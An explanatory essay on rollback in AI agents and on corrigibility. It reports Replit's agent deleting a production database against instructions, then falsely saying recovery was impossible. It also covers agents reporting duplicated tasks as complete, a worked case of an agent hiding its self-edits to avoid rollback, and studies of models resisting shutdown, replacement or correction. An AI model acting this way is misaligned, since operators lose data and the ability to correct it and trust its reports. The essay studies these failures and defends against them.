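Correcting the memories of the shop's two agents does not inform the dozen customers who heard that they had 45 days to return a lamp. Some may already have returned one and received a refund. Many agent products now offer checkpoints and one-click rollback, but these restore saved state on the agent's side, and products differ in what they save.

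### What current products restore

Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, checkpoints cover only changes that the model made with its file-editing tools. Restoring one doesn't bring back a file that the model deleted with a shell command, and it doesn't undo most edits by subagents. Anthropic advises users to keep a permanent history in git.

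Developers who build their own agents on the same software get a narrower function, which restores files on the local disk but leaves the conversation as it was (Anthropic, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*).

Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps, saves much more. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint includes the project files, the conversation, the agent's memory and the connected database. But a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and then only the development database, the copy used for building and testing. The production database, which holds the data of the app's real users, needs a separate restore. A user who has gone back too far can roll forward again.

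Hermes Agent can save project files before it edits them or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the software also takes a snapshot of the current state before a rollback, so the user can reverse the rollback. It records a fingerprint of each file the agent writes and skips any file that no longer matches, which protects the user's later edits. But a rollback removes only the latest turn of the conversation. If the checkpoint is five turns old, the other four turns still describe work that the rollback undid. The listed triggers for a checkpoint don't include the tool that writes MEMORY.md, so users shouldn't count on a rollback to reverse an agent's edits to its own memory.

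| Product | On by default | What a rollback can restore | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Files changed with the editing tools, the conversation, or both | Files changed by shell commands, most edits by subagents |
| Replit | Yes | Project files, conversation and agent memory; the development database if selected | The production database |
| Hermes Agent | No | Project files, and the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier turns, files over 10 MB, work inside containers |

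None of these functions can recall a payment or a message. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents, including some that save a whole sandbox with its running programs. They describe the situation after any rollback as a mixture:

```
after rollback = restored parts, in their old state
               + other parts of the agent, in whatever state they are in
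               + the outside world, in its present state
```

Restoring only part of an agent's state may leave a mixture of old and new that no uninterrupted run could have produced. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent removes malicious code from a project, and a scan then finds the project clean. If someone restores the earlier files but keeps the agent's record of the scan, the malicious code is back and the agent still has a genuine scan result that marks the project as safe. Wu and colleagues tested five systems and found that failures of this general kind were common, and that their form depended on what each system restored.

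### The deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the business community he founded. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then misinformed him about recovery. In a post of 19 July, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. Fortune (2025) also reported that he recovered the data, but said he did it manually. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

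Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had accepted the answer, he would have given up data that he could still recover. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. It is safer for operators to try the restore themselves, from an account that the agent doesn't control, because the agent can be as wrong about its backups as about anything else.

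The ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, not a restriction enforced by software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and work on a planning-only mode. Separation is the most useful of these for guarding against a repeat because it limits what a mistaken command can reach, even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

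Replit currently leaves the database out of a rollback by default, which is sensible because restoring an old copy would erase everything users had entered since. But a user who rolls back after a deletion like Lemkin's will see her code return and may wrongly assume that the data has returned too.

### How a restore can cause a second payment

A rollback can also do new harm. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob:

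1. The software saves a checkpoint after the agent has checked the details and before it pays.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the payment.
3. The agent crashes before it finishes the task, and the software restores the checkpoint.
4. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it makes up a new reference number and pays again.
5. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and accepts it.

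Bob now has $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. An agent that isn't restored has little reason to pay twice, so the comparison mainly confirms that the restore caused the duplicates. The test was small, but the mechanism doesn't depend on details of that model.

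Banks and other services protect customers against repeated requests with idempotency keys. The sender attaches a key that identifies one intended action, and the service carries out that action only once, even if it receives the key again. This works for an ordinary program that repeats its request exactly. A language model writes the request again, and the new version can differ slightly. Even at settings meant to make its output predictable, small rounding differences in the processors can change its words. If the reference number serves as the key and the model writes a different one, the bank treats the repeat as a new request. An ordinary program would have the same problem if it generated a new random key after each restart, so programmers save the key before the first attempt.

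Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them, including duplicate emails and customer charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

Restoring an agent to a point before it used a manager's single-use approval can also give it that approval again. When the simulated service checked only that an approval was genuine, it accepted a used one in both trials. When it also kept a list of used approvals, it refused every one on the list. Without such a list, one approval may authorize two actions, so the safeguard of prior approval can depend on a record that a rollback doesn't change. Someone could deliberately exploit either problem, which is a reason to restrict who can trigger a restore.

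### Recording effects outside the checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues propose to keep a log of irreversible tool calls outside the state that a restore changes. After a restore, a small model compares each new call with the log. Suppose the log contains a payment of $500 to Bob:

| New call after the restore | Response |
|---|---|
| $500 to Bob, with a new reference number | Return the receipt of the first payment and send nothing |
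| $500 to Carol | Block the call, show the log entry, and continue only if someone declares a new branch of the task |
| An action that relies on a used approval | Tell the agent that the approval is spent |

The second row allows for a legitimate change of plan, since people often rewind an agent to try something else. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this system yet, and they point out that the model doing the comparison could make mistakes. For example, if Bob is owed two separate payments of $500, the model might mistake the second for a repeat and return the old receipt, and the agent would then report a payment that never happened.

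Duplicates also occur without a restore, when a request fails in a way that leaves its outcome unclear. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this in 25,930 trials with nine models and six simulated services. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did well in only one of these situations:

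| What happened to the request | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out only after a delay | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When a confirmation got lost, the models checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. This fails if the original request is still on its way. The agent can't tell a delayed request from a lost one when it checks, so an agent that resends after a loss will also resend after a long enough delay. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. In the third case, the agent never sees an error, so it has no reason to check.

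Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the share of trials with a duplicate action fell from 28% to 4%, and an agent that reused its original key never caused a duplicate after a delayed request. Waiting was a poor substitute when delays varied widely. When the agent waited up to an hour before each retry, 84% of trials completed every action exactly once, taking about 50 simulated minutes on average. When the scaffold attached keys automatically, 94% did, and the average time was 1.5 minutes.

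A restored agent is in a worse position than Li's agents, because it has no record of an earlier request to look for. Li suggests that the scaffold assign one key to each intended action and replace any new key the model generates. If the scaffold also kept that key outside the checkpoint, the restored agent's second payment to Bob would carry the first key, and the bank would return the first receipt. Neither study tested this combination, and the scaffold would still have to recognise that the reworded request is the same one. *AgentRewind* takes a related approach. According to Li, it treats external calls as irreversible and replays them from a log.

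An operator can't rely on the agent to tell her about a duplicate. In 90% of the trials that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

### The output commit problem

Zheng and colleagues identify the double payment as a case of the output commit problem, which computer scientists studied long before language models. A cash machine shows the difficulty. If its program crashes and goes back to a state from before a withdrawal, the program can forget the withdrawal, but it can't retrieve the banknotes. The program must therefore secure its state before it releases anything that it can't recall. For the payment to Bob, this means the following:

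1. The agent prepares the payment but holds it back.
2. The software saves the agent's state, including the amount, the recipient and the reference number, where a crash can't erase it.
3. Only then does the software send the payment.

After a crash, the agent returns to a state that includes the payment and its reference number. It may not know whether it sent the payment before the crash, but it can safely resend the request with the same number.

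Like message replay, this rule comes from crash recovery. A person who deliberately rolls an agent back chooses an earlier state, possibly one from before the payment, and so discards the record that the rule was meant to secure. The software can therefore either keep a log that survives every rollback, as Zheng and colleagues propose, or delay the output until nobody is likely to want an earlier state.

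*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that delays output. It groups an agent's actions into a transaction that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Changes to local files and data happen at once but remain reversible, while emails, payments and other external effects wait. The system commits the transaction only if three conditions hold:

```
commit only if  the transaction fits the user's current intent,
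                the agent's authority and the policy
           and  its external effects are still on hold
           and  the local state can still be restored
```

If the system holds external actions back until a check passes, it can respond to a failed check by discarding the local changes and sending nothing. Once an action has taken effect outside the system, the system can only record it or try to compensate for it. Holding actions back works for an email that nobody is waiting for, but less well for a booking, because the agent may need the confirmation number before it can continue.

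### Why a refund doesn't restore the first state

When an effect has already gone out, the remaining option is usually a compensating action, such as a refund. Suppose a customer has $700 in her account when a shop's agent charges her $500 twice for one order, and her bank charges a fee for overdrawn accounts:

| Event | Her balance |
|---|---|
| Before the order | $700 |
| Correct charge of $500 | $200 |
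| Duplicate charge of $500 | -$300 |
| Overdraft fee of $35 | -$335 |
| Refund of $500 | $165 |

The shop's books are correct again, but the customer is $35 short, and another payment may have bounced while her account was empty. Li's scoring counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, on the grounds that "a refunded double charge was still charged". If the shop learned of the fee, a second compensation could cover it.

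Compensation can also go wrong. An agent might refund the correct charge as well as the duplicate, and Li's tests check for this kind of damage. In the Bob example, the money is in Bob's account, so recovering it may depend on his agreement.

People need to know what the agent did before they can compensate for it. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the stored records that justified it. If the shop had done this, the manager could use the false 45-day rule to find the twelve customers and any refunds. She might then honour the promise to those twelve, which would cost the shop some money but spare the customers a second, contradictory message. A rollback function could not make that choice, because it depends on what the shop owes them.

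### The case for checking afterwards

Despite these limits, there is a good argument for letting agents act first and having people review the result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *GoEX* that people usually approve a model's code or commands before they run, although code is hard to understand by reading. They argue that the result is often much easier to judge. For instance, a person who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet can see at a glance whether the columns are right, but might miss an error in the script that moved them.

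The argument holds only if the person can undo the action or the possible damage has a limit that she accepts in advance. Patil and colleagues give the example of a user who will risk an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but won't give it access to her bank account.

Their software offers two ways to undo a change to a database or a folder. In one, a model writes a reverse command, which the software can test on a small mock copy. In the other, the software relies on saved versions, using git for files. For databases, it makes the change inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the change. Saved versions give a firmer guarantee than a reverse command, but other users of a database may have to wait for the transaction to finish. In the later EvoUndo results, a plain copy did better than an undo written by a model, which is another reason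 to use saved versions where possible.

An open transaction lets the user see and judge the result of a change before it is final and before anyone else depends on it. Patil and colleagues suggest that other services could offer something similar through dry runs, which show what a request would do without carrying it out.

For actions without an undo, the software limits the agent's access. If a request mentions Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent gets credentials for Slack but not for the bank. This restricts which service a mistake can affect, but the agent can still send a confidential message to the wrong colleague. Deleting a Slack message, which Patil and colleagues count as an undo, reverses the action only if nobody has read the message.

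Patil and colleagues argue plausibly that people judge results more easily, but they don't test this on people. The claim is least convincing when the result doesn't reveal the fault. They concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. A report can have a tidy conclusion whether or not anyone did the work. Lemkin had a similar problem before the deletion, when Replit's agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports. Some faults also show up only across many cases. For example, Wang and Qi's live edits changed about 17% of outcomes beyond noise, while the success rate barely changed.

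### Which actions still need approval

Checking afterwards therefore requires a fault that someone will notice, early enough for the undo or the damage limit to work. Applied to common actions, this gives roughly the following division:

| Action | What can be reversed | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a folder under version control | The whole edit, if nothing has used it yet | Afterwards |
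| Change a database inside an open transaction | The whole change | After the change, before it becomes final |
| Delete an email from the user's mailbox | The deletion, if the software kept a copy | Afterwards |
| Order a pizza | Often nothing, but the loss is small | Afterwards, with a spending limit |
| Post in a small team's chat | The post, but not what people have read | Afterwards for routine matters, before for confidential ones |
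| Charge a customer | The amount, but not the consequences | Before, above a set amount |
| Delete records from a production database | The records in the last backup | Before |
| Send an email to a client | Nothing, after the first moments | Before |
| Erase a person's data at her request | Nothing, if the erasure is complete | Before |

Safeguards can make some actions easier to undo. A mail program that holds every message for an hour makes sending reversible for that hour, although this helps only if someone checks the held messages in time. A tested backup of the production database makes a deletion less serious, provided the agent can't delete the backup too.

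A damage limit has to apply to the total as well as to each action. One mistaken $20 pizza order costs little, but an agent that reorders after every failed delivery could spend a great deal. The running total has to be stored outside the checkpoint. Otherwise each restore resets it, and an agent that has spent its whole budget can spend it again.

An agent may also need to involve a person when it can't tell whether a request succeeded. In Li's tests, when the strongest models had no way to look this up, they asked a simulated human operator in 87% of the trials where a fault occurred. They caused duplicates in 13% of these trials, compared with about 30% for requests that they could look up but that had no protection against repeats. The simulated operator always knew what had happened. A real one might not, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

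A self-edit and the actions it leads to can fall in different rows of the table. The earlier edit that let an agent send routine email without asking is easy to undo, but it removes the approval step from an action that nobody can take back. Operators should therefore sort edits by the least reversible action that the new text allows, much as L3M rates tools, and review this one before it takes effect. Sorting edits by how easily the file can be restored would let it through without review.

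## Whether an agent will accept being reversed

An agent may resist being restored to an earlier version even when its operator has the means to restore it. Git may hold a perfect copy of the old instruction file, but an agent working from the new one could delete backups, mislabel its edit or argue against the restore. An agent may also be willing to go back when it can't, because nobody saved the earlier version. An engineer can test the storage by trying a restore, but cooperation is harder to test because an agent that goes along with a test may behave differently when it has something to lose.

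### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. It may create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

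If the operator restores the line that the agent changed to let itself send routine email without asking, the first condition bars the agent from putting its own version back. The second bars it from hiding the edit behind a commit message such as "Refine tone". The third requires it to speak up if the nightly backup has stopped working, so permitting every restore isn't enough. The fourth requires the version of the agent that loads the new text to be as easy to correct as the version that wrote it.

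### Why preventing a rollback can pay

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent scores every outcome, weights the scores by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. It can have a reason to resist correction even if nobody intended to give it one.

Suppose the email agent's score is the number of client requests it completes in a week. It completes 100 under its new rule and 80 under the old one. If it reports the edit plainly, there is a 50% chance that the operator will roll it back. If it hides the edit, the chance falls to 10%, but the effort costs it two requests:

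```
report the edit:  0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100      = 90
hide the edit:    0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 100 - 2  = 96
```

Hiding raises the agent's expected score whenever the drop in the chance of a rollback, multiplied by the loss a rollback would cause, is greater than the loss from hiding. Here, hiding avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20, or 8, and loses only 2. A score that counts the rollback as a loss is enough to produce this behavior, even if the agent has no fear of being changed. The agent may even understand that the operator wanted something else, but it still chooses by its score.

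The operator could penalize the agent for hiding edits. Soares and colleagues object that a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. If the rule requires a notice for every edit, for example, the agent could bury the important notice among 200 trivial ones.

### Utility indifference and where it fails

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing the gain instead. He imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. If the AI gives being blown up the same score as carrying on, it has no reason to seize the detonator. For the email agent, the operator would add 20 points to the outcome with a rollback, which is exactly what the agent would lose:

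```
report the edit:  0.5 × (80 + 20) + 0.5 × 100  = 100
hide the edit:    0.1 × (78 + 20) + 0.9 × 98   = 98
```

Hiding now only wastes effort, but the bonus has to be the right size. If it were 5 points, the agent would still do better by hiding, and if it were 40, it would do better by provoking a rollback than by carrying on. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent whose bonus is too large might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button.

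A fixed bonus also becomes wrong as the agent's prospects change, so Soares and colleagues analysed a version that recalculates it for each action the agent considers:

```
bonus = expected score without a rollback
        - expected score with a rollback
```

They proved that an agent with this bonus won't accept any loss in its ordinary score, however small, just to change the chance of being shut down. But the same proof implies that it won't accept any loss to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the email agent can delete its old versions, which frees enough storage for one more request a week:

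| Action | Score without a rollback | Score if the operator tries one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old versions | 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Delete them | 101 | 0 + 101 = 101 |

The agent deletes them because the bonus makes up for the failed restore, however bad the failure is for the operator. This violates the fourth condition, which matters most for an agent that rewrites itself.

The other failure is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the bonus raises the score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the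 odds of heads haven't changed. An email agent with this bonus might arrange its own rollback after every bad week.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might prevent this second failure. They considered the neglect of the shutdown mechanism harder to fix, and in 2015 they had no formula that met all their requirements. Later researchers have proved that other designs meet similar requirements, but only under stated assumptions.

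Language models don't calculate a score like this when they choose an action. The theory identifies an incentive, but training may strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to act on it, so finding out how models behave takes experiments.

### When an edit changes the response to correction

An agent's edit to its own instructions can change whether it will accept having that edit reversed. Suppose an agent loses some notes in a disk error and adds "Protect your working rules from accidental loss" to its instruction file. The line is sensible, and the agent that wrote it might have accepted any rollback. But once the next session loads the line, the agent may treat the operator's restore as an accidental loss. If the operator tested the agent's cooperation before the edit, the result may no longer hold.

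Armstrong expected a self-improving agent to replace one indifferent set of goals with another, but pointed out that this isn't guaranteed, and that the agent could defeat the purpose of the indifference by changing something else. He suggested keeping the part that produces the indifference in one place where people can easily verify it. The equivalent for an OpenClaw or Letta agent is to put the rules about accepting correction in a file that the agent can't edit, though a line in its memory could still contradict them.

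There is some evidence that a few statements about a model's identity can change which corrections it accepts. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several ideas of what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its running process or its goal. The dialogues explained what the model is and when it ends, but expressed no preferences or intentions. They then told the model about a proposed change, said that both options met the team's requirements, and let it decide.

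This table averages the five models' rejection rates from the paper's detailed results:

| Proposed change | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with what would change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete the old ones | 53% | 71% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% |
| Retire the model series | 39% | 82% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% |

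The training clearly raised resistance to three of the five changes. The paper's text reports a rise of 8 to 52 percentage points over the untrained models for all five, but its detailed results don't support this. The reported figures are much closer to the increases over the other trained versions.

Identity statements could also lower resistance. Models fine-tuned to identify with their whole series rejected new weights in only 5% of cases, new goals in 33% and new preferences in 41%. If an identity statement in an instruction file had the same effect, editing it could make an agent harder or easier to correct. However, Hao and Ho fine-tuned the models, which changes their weights, and didn't test instruction files.

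The high rates for untrained models are also weaker evidence of resistance than they look. The operator had invited the model to decide and gave no reason for the change, so declining was a permitted and often cautious answer. Unlike in this test, an operator who rolls back a harmful edit has a reason for doing so. One untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, refused to decide in most cases, so some of its percentages are based on only about ten answers.

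In another scenario, the models configured their own successor. In 96% of answers, the untrained models chose one that takes instructions from the operator. Models trained to identify with their series, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of answers, and they chose about as often to train the successor to see itself as their continuation. This is relevant to the fourth condition, although here too the models were choosing from a list and hadn't been instructed otherwise.

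### How models respond to being replaced

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' recommendations changed with their role, instead of asking models what they wanted. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares the test scores of its current system with those of a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted a case of self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role and switching in the second.

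The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. In the role of the current system, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed in the other role. The effect was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better, and it persisted even when keeping the old system was an explicit security risk. Longer reasoning reduced the effect, and the rate for Qwen3-30B was 76.6% in its ordinary version but 33.2% in the version trained to reason.

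A model that answered at random would score 25%, so the lower rates are weak evidence. The high rates can't be due to chance, because random answers would produce the opposite reversal equally often, and models almost never made it. But the models may have been role-playing as advocates for whichever system the prompt assigned to them. No model faced its own replacement, and newer models have since superseded most of those tested.

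Describing the replacement as a continuation of the current system lowered the rate. Similarly, Hao and Ho found that models trained to identify with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, but in 18% when an unrelated model would. A rollback falls between these two cases, because the earlier version has the same model but different instructions or memories. Describing the rollback as a return to the agent's own earlier version might reduce resistance, but neither study tested this.

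Agents that can act have also reportedly resisted shutdown. Migliarini and colleagues cite a 2025 report of this by Schlatter and colleagues, and a criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that conflicting instructions may have caused the behaviour.

None of these experiments rolls back an agent's own self-edit and records whether the agent resists, and a search found no others that do. Tallam reverted an edited self-description but measured only whether the old behaviour returned. A direct test could let an agent edit its instructions, work with them for a while, and then learn that the operator will restore the old text. Researchers would give the agent access to a copy of the repository and count deletions, hidden copies and misleading reports. Because agents sometimes delete files by mistake, the test would also need a comparison group of agents that are told about an unrelated change.

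### A copy the agent can't reach

If a protected remote, or a guardian like Exo's, keeps the agent from changing or deleting the saved versions, an operator can restore the old text whatever the agent would prefer. This is a good reason to build such protection, because the restore itself doesn't depend on knowing the agent's motives.

But in the earlier calculation, the agent cut the chance of a rollback from 50% to 10% by making the edit harder to notice, without touching any saved version. Even a perfect backup does not remove the agent's incentive to make its edits harder to notice.

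Automatic monitoring helps only with the faults it measures. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their harness can't detect damage to behaviour that its saved cases never test, even though the agent can't edit those cases. The weaker check it uses when replay is impossible can't detect damage to other tasks at all.

The agent may also influence the person who decides whether to reverse it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, the model served as a university's help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user asked several times for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university leave the assistant available, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up and the risks of the transition. It didn't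 refuse or lie. Because the researchers had trained it to argue this way, the example shows what such influence looks like but doesn't indicate how common it is.

An agent's arguments against a rollback can be hard to dismiss because they may be true. An agent with a month of notes does lose something in a rollback. An agent can also discourage a restore by mistake, as Replit's agent did when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The operator should therefore base her decision on evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as git's diff, the mail server's log or a client's complaint.

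Even if nobody obstructs a restore, it can bring back a faulty agent, because every saved version may share the flaw, as with archives of earlier agents. Rolling back a self-edit always leaves some reason to suspect the restored version, because that version wrote the bad edit.

Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a more capable system might find a way around its restraints. They had smarter-than-human systems in mind, so the argument is less urgent for an agent that manages someone's email. Even there, a cooperative agent could report that the backup job has failed or point out a flaw that the operator has missed, which a protected copy can't do.

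### The same edit again

Suppose the email agent had changed its rule because a client complained about slow replies. The operator restores the old text, and then another client complains. The agent has the same model and instructions as before and much the same input, so it may well make the same edit again. If each complaint leads to the edit with a probability of 30%, the chance that it returns within five complaints is 1 - 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This can happen even if the agent is perfectly corrigible and accepts every rollback.

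One remedy is to keep a lesson from the discarded version. Yu, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), on agents that make mistakes during long tasks. Their software saves a checkpoint before each action. The agent can ask for a rollback and give a reason, but it can't choose how far back to go. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to approve the request. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress every four to eight steps, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck.

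If the reviewer approves, another step picks the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the problem. Before restoring it, the software records what the agent has learned about its surroundings, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It stores these notes outside the checkpoint so they survive the rollback. The notes leave out the agent's current position and possessions, because the rollback would make those details wrong.

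In one simulated household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It searched three cabinets, took a spray bottle by mistake and put that on the toilet instead. The software returned it to the moment before it took the spray bottle but kept the notes on what the cabinets contained. The agent then went to the countertop, which it hadn't searched, and found the soap bottle.

To see what each part contributed, Yu and colleagues ran 271 simulated science tasks with only the notes, with only the rollback, and with both:

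| Model | Success with notes only | Success with rollback only | Success with both | Rollbacks per task: rollback only | Rollbacks per task: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% | 1.89 | 1.27 |

For the two stronger models, keeping the notes raised success by 5.5 to 7.4 percentage points over rollback alone, and the agents needed about 30% fewer rollbacks. This fits the idea that a lesson prevents repeated mistakes, although the researchers didn't count repetitions directly. The smallest model gained only about three tasks out of 271, which could easily be chance. Rollback alone also wasn't a fully clean restore, because the notes were withheld from the acting agent but the rest of the recovery system could still use them.

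### When the lesson is wrong

A failed task shows the risk. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it could hold only one object and had picked up a hand towel first, so every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens". The reviewer blamed the sink and the objects, and the claim that the cloth couldn't be picked up ended up in the notes.

The early rollbacks didn't go back far enough, so the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth rollback returned it to the beginning, empty-handed, and the task was solvable again. The agent immediately picked up the towel, while its notes still led it to avoid the cloth. It used up its 100 steps without finishing. In this case, a completely clean restart would at least have removed the false belief.

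Yu and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of error. Their instructions tell the model to state the conditions under which an action failed, because a bare note that something doesn't work rules it out in every situation. The model still wrote overly general notes.

They rolled back attempts at a task, not self-edits, so their success rates don't carry over directly, but the choice between a clean rollback and a lesson is similar. After a clean rollback, the email agent has no record that its edit caused trouble. A note such as "Never email clients" would prevent the same trouble but also block messages the operator has approved. A better note would give the condition: "When clients complain about slow replies, ask the operator. Don't remove the approval step."

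The operator should write that note herself and keep it where the agent can't edit it. If the agent writes the note, it may reintroduce the reasoning behind the discarded edit. She should also leave out how she discovered the edit. A cooperative agent doesn't need that information, and an agent with a reason to keep its edits could use it to hide the next one.
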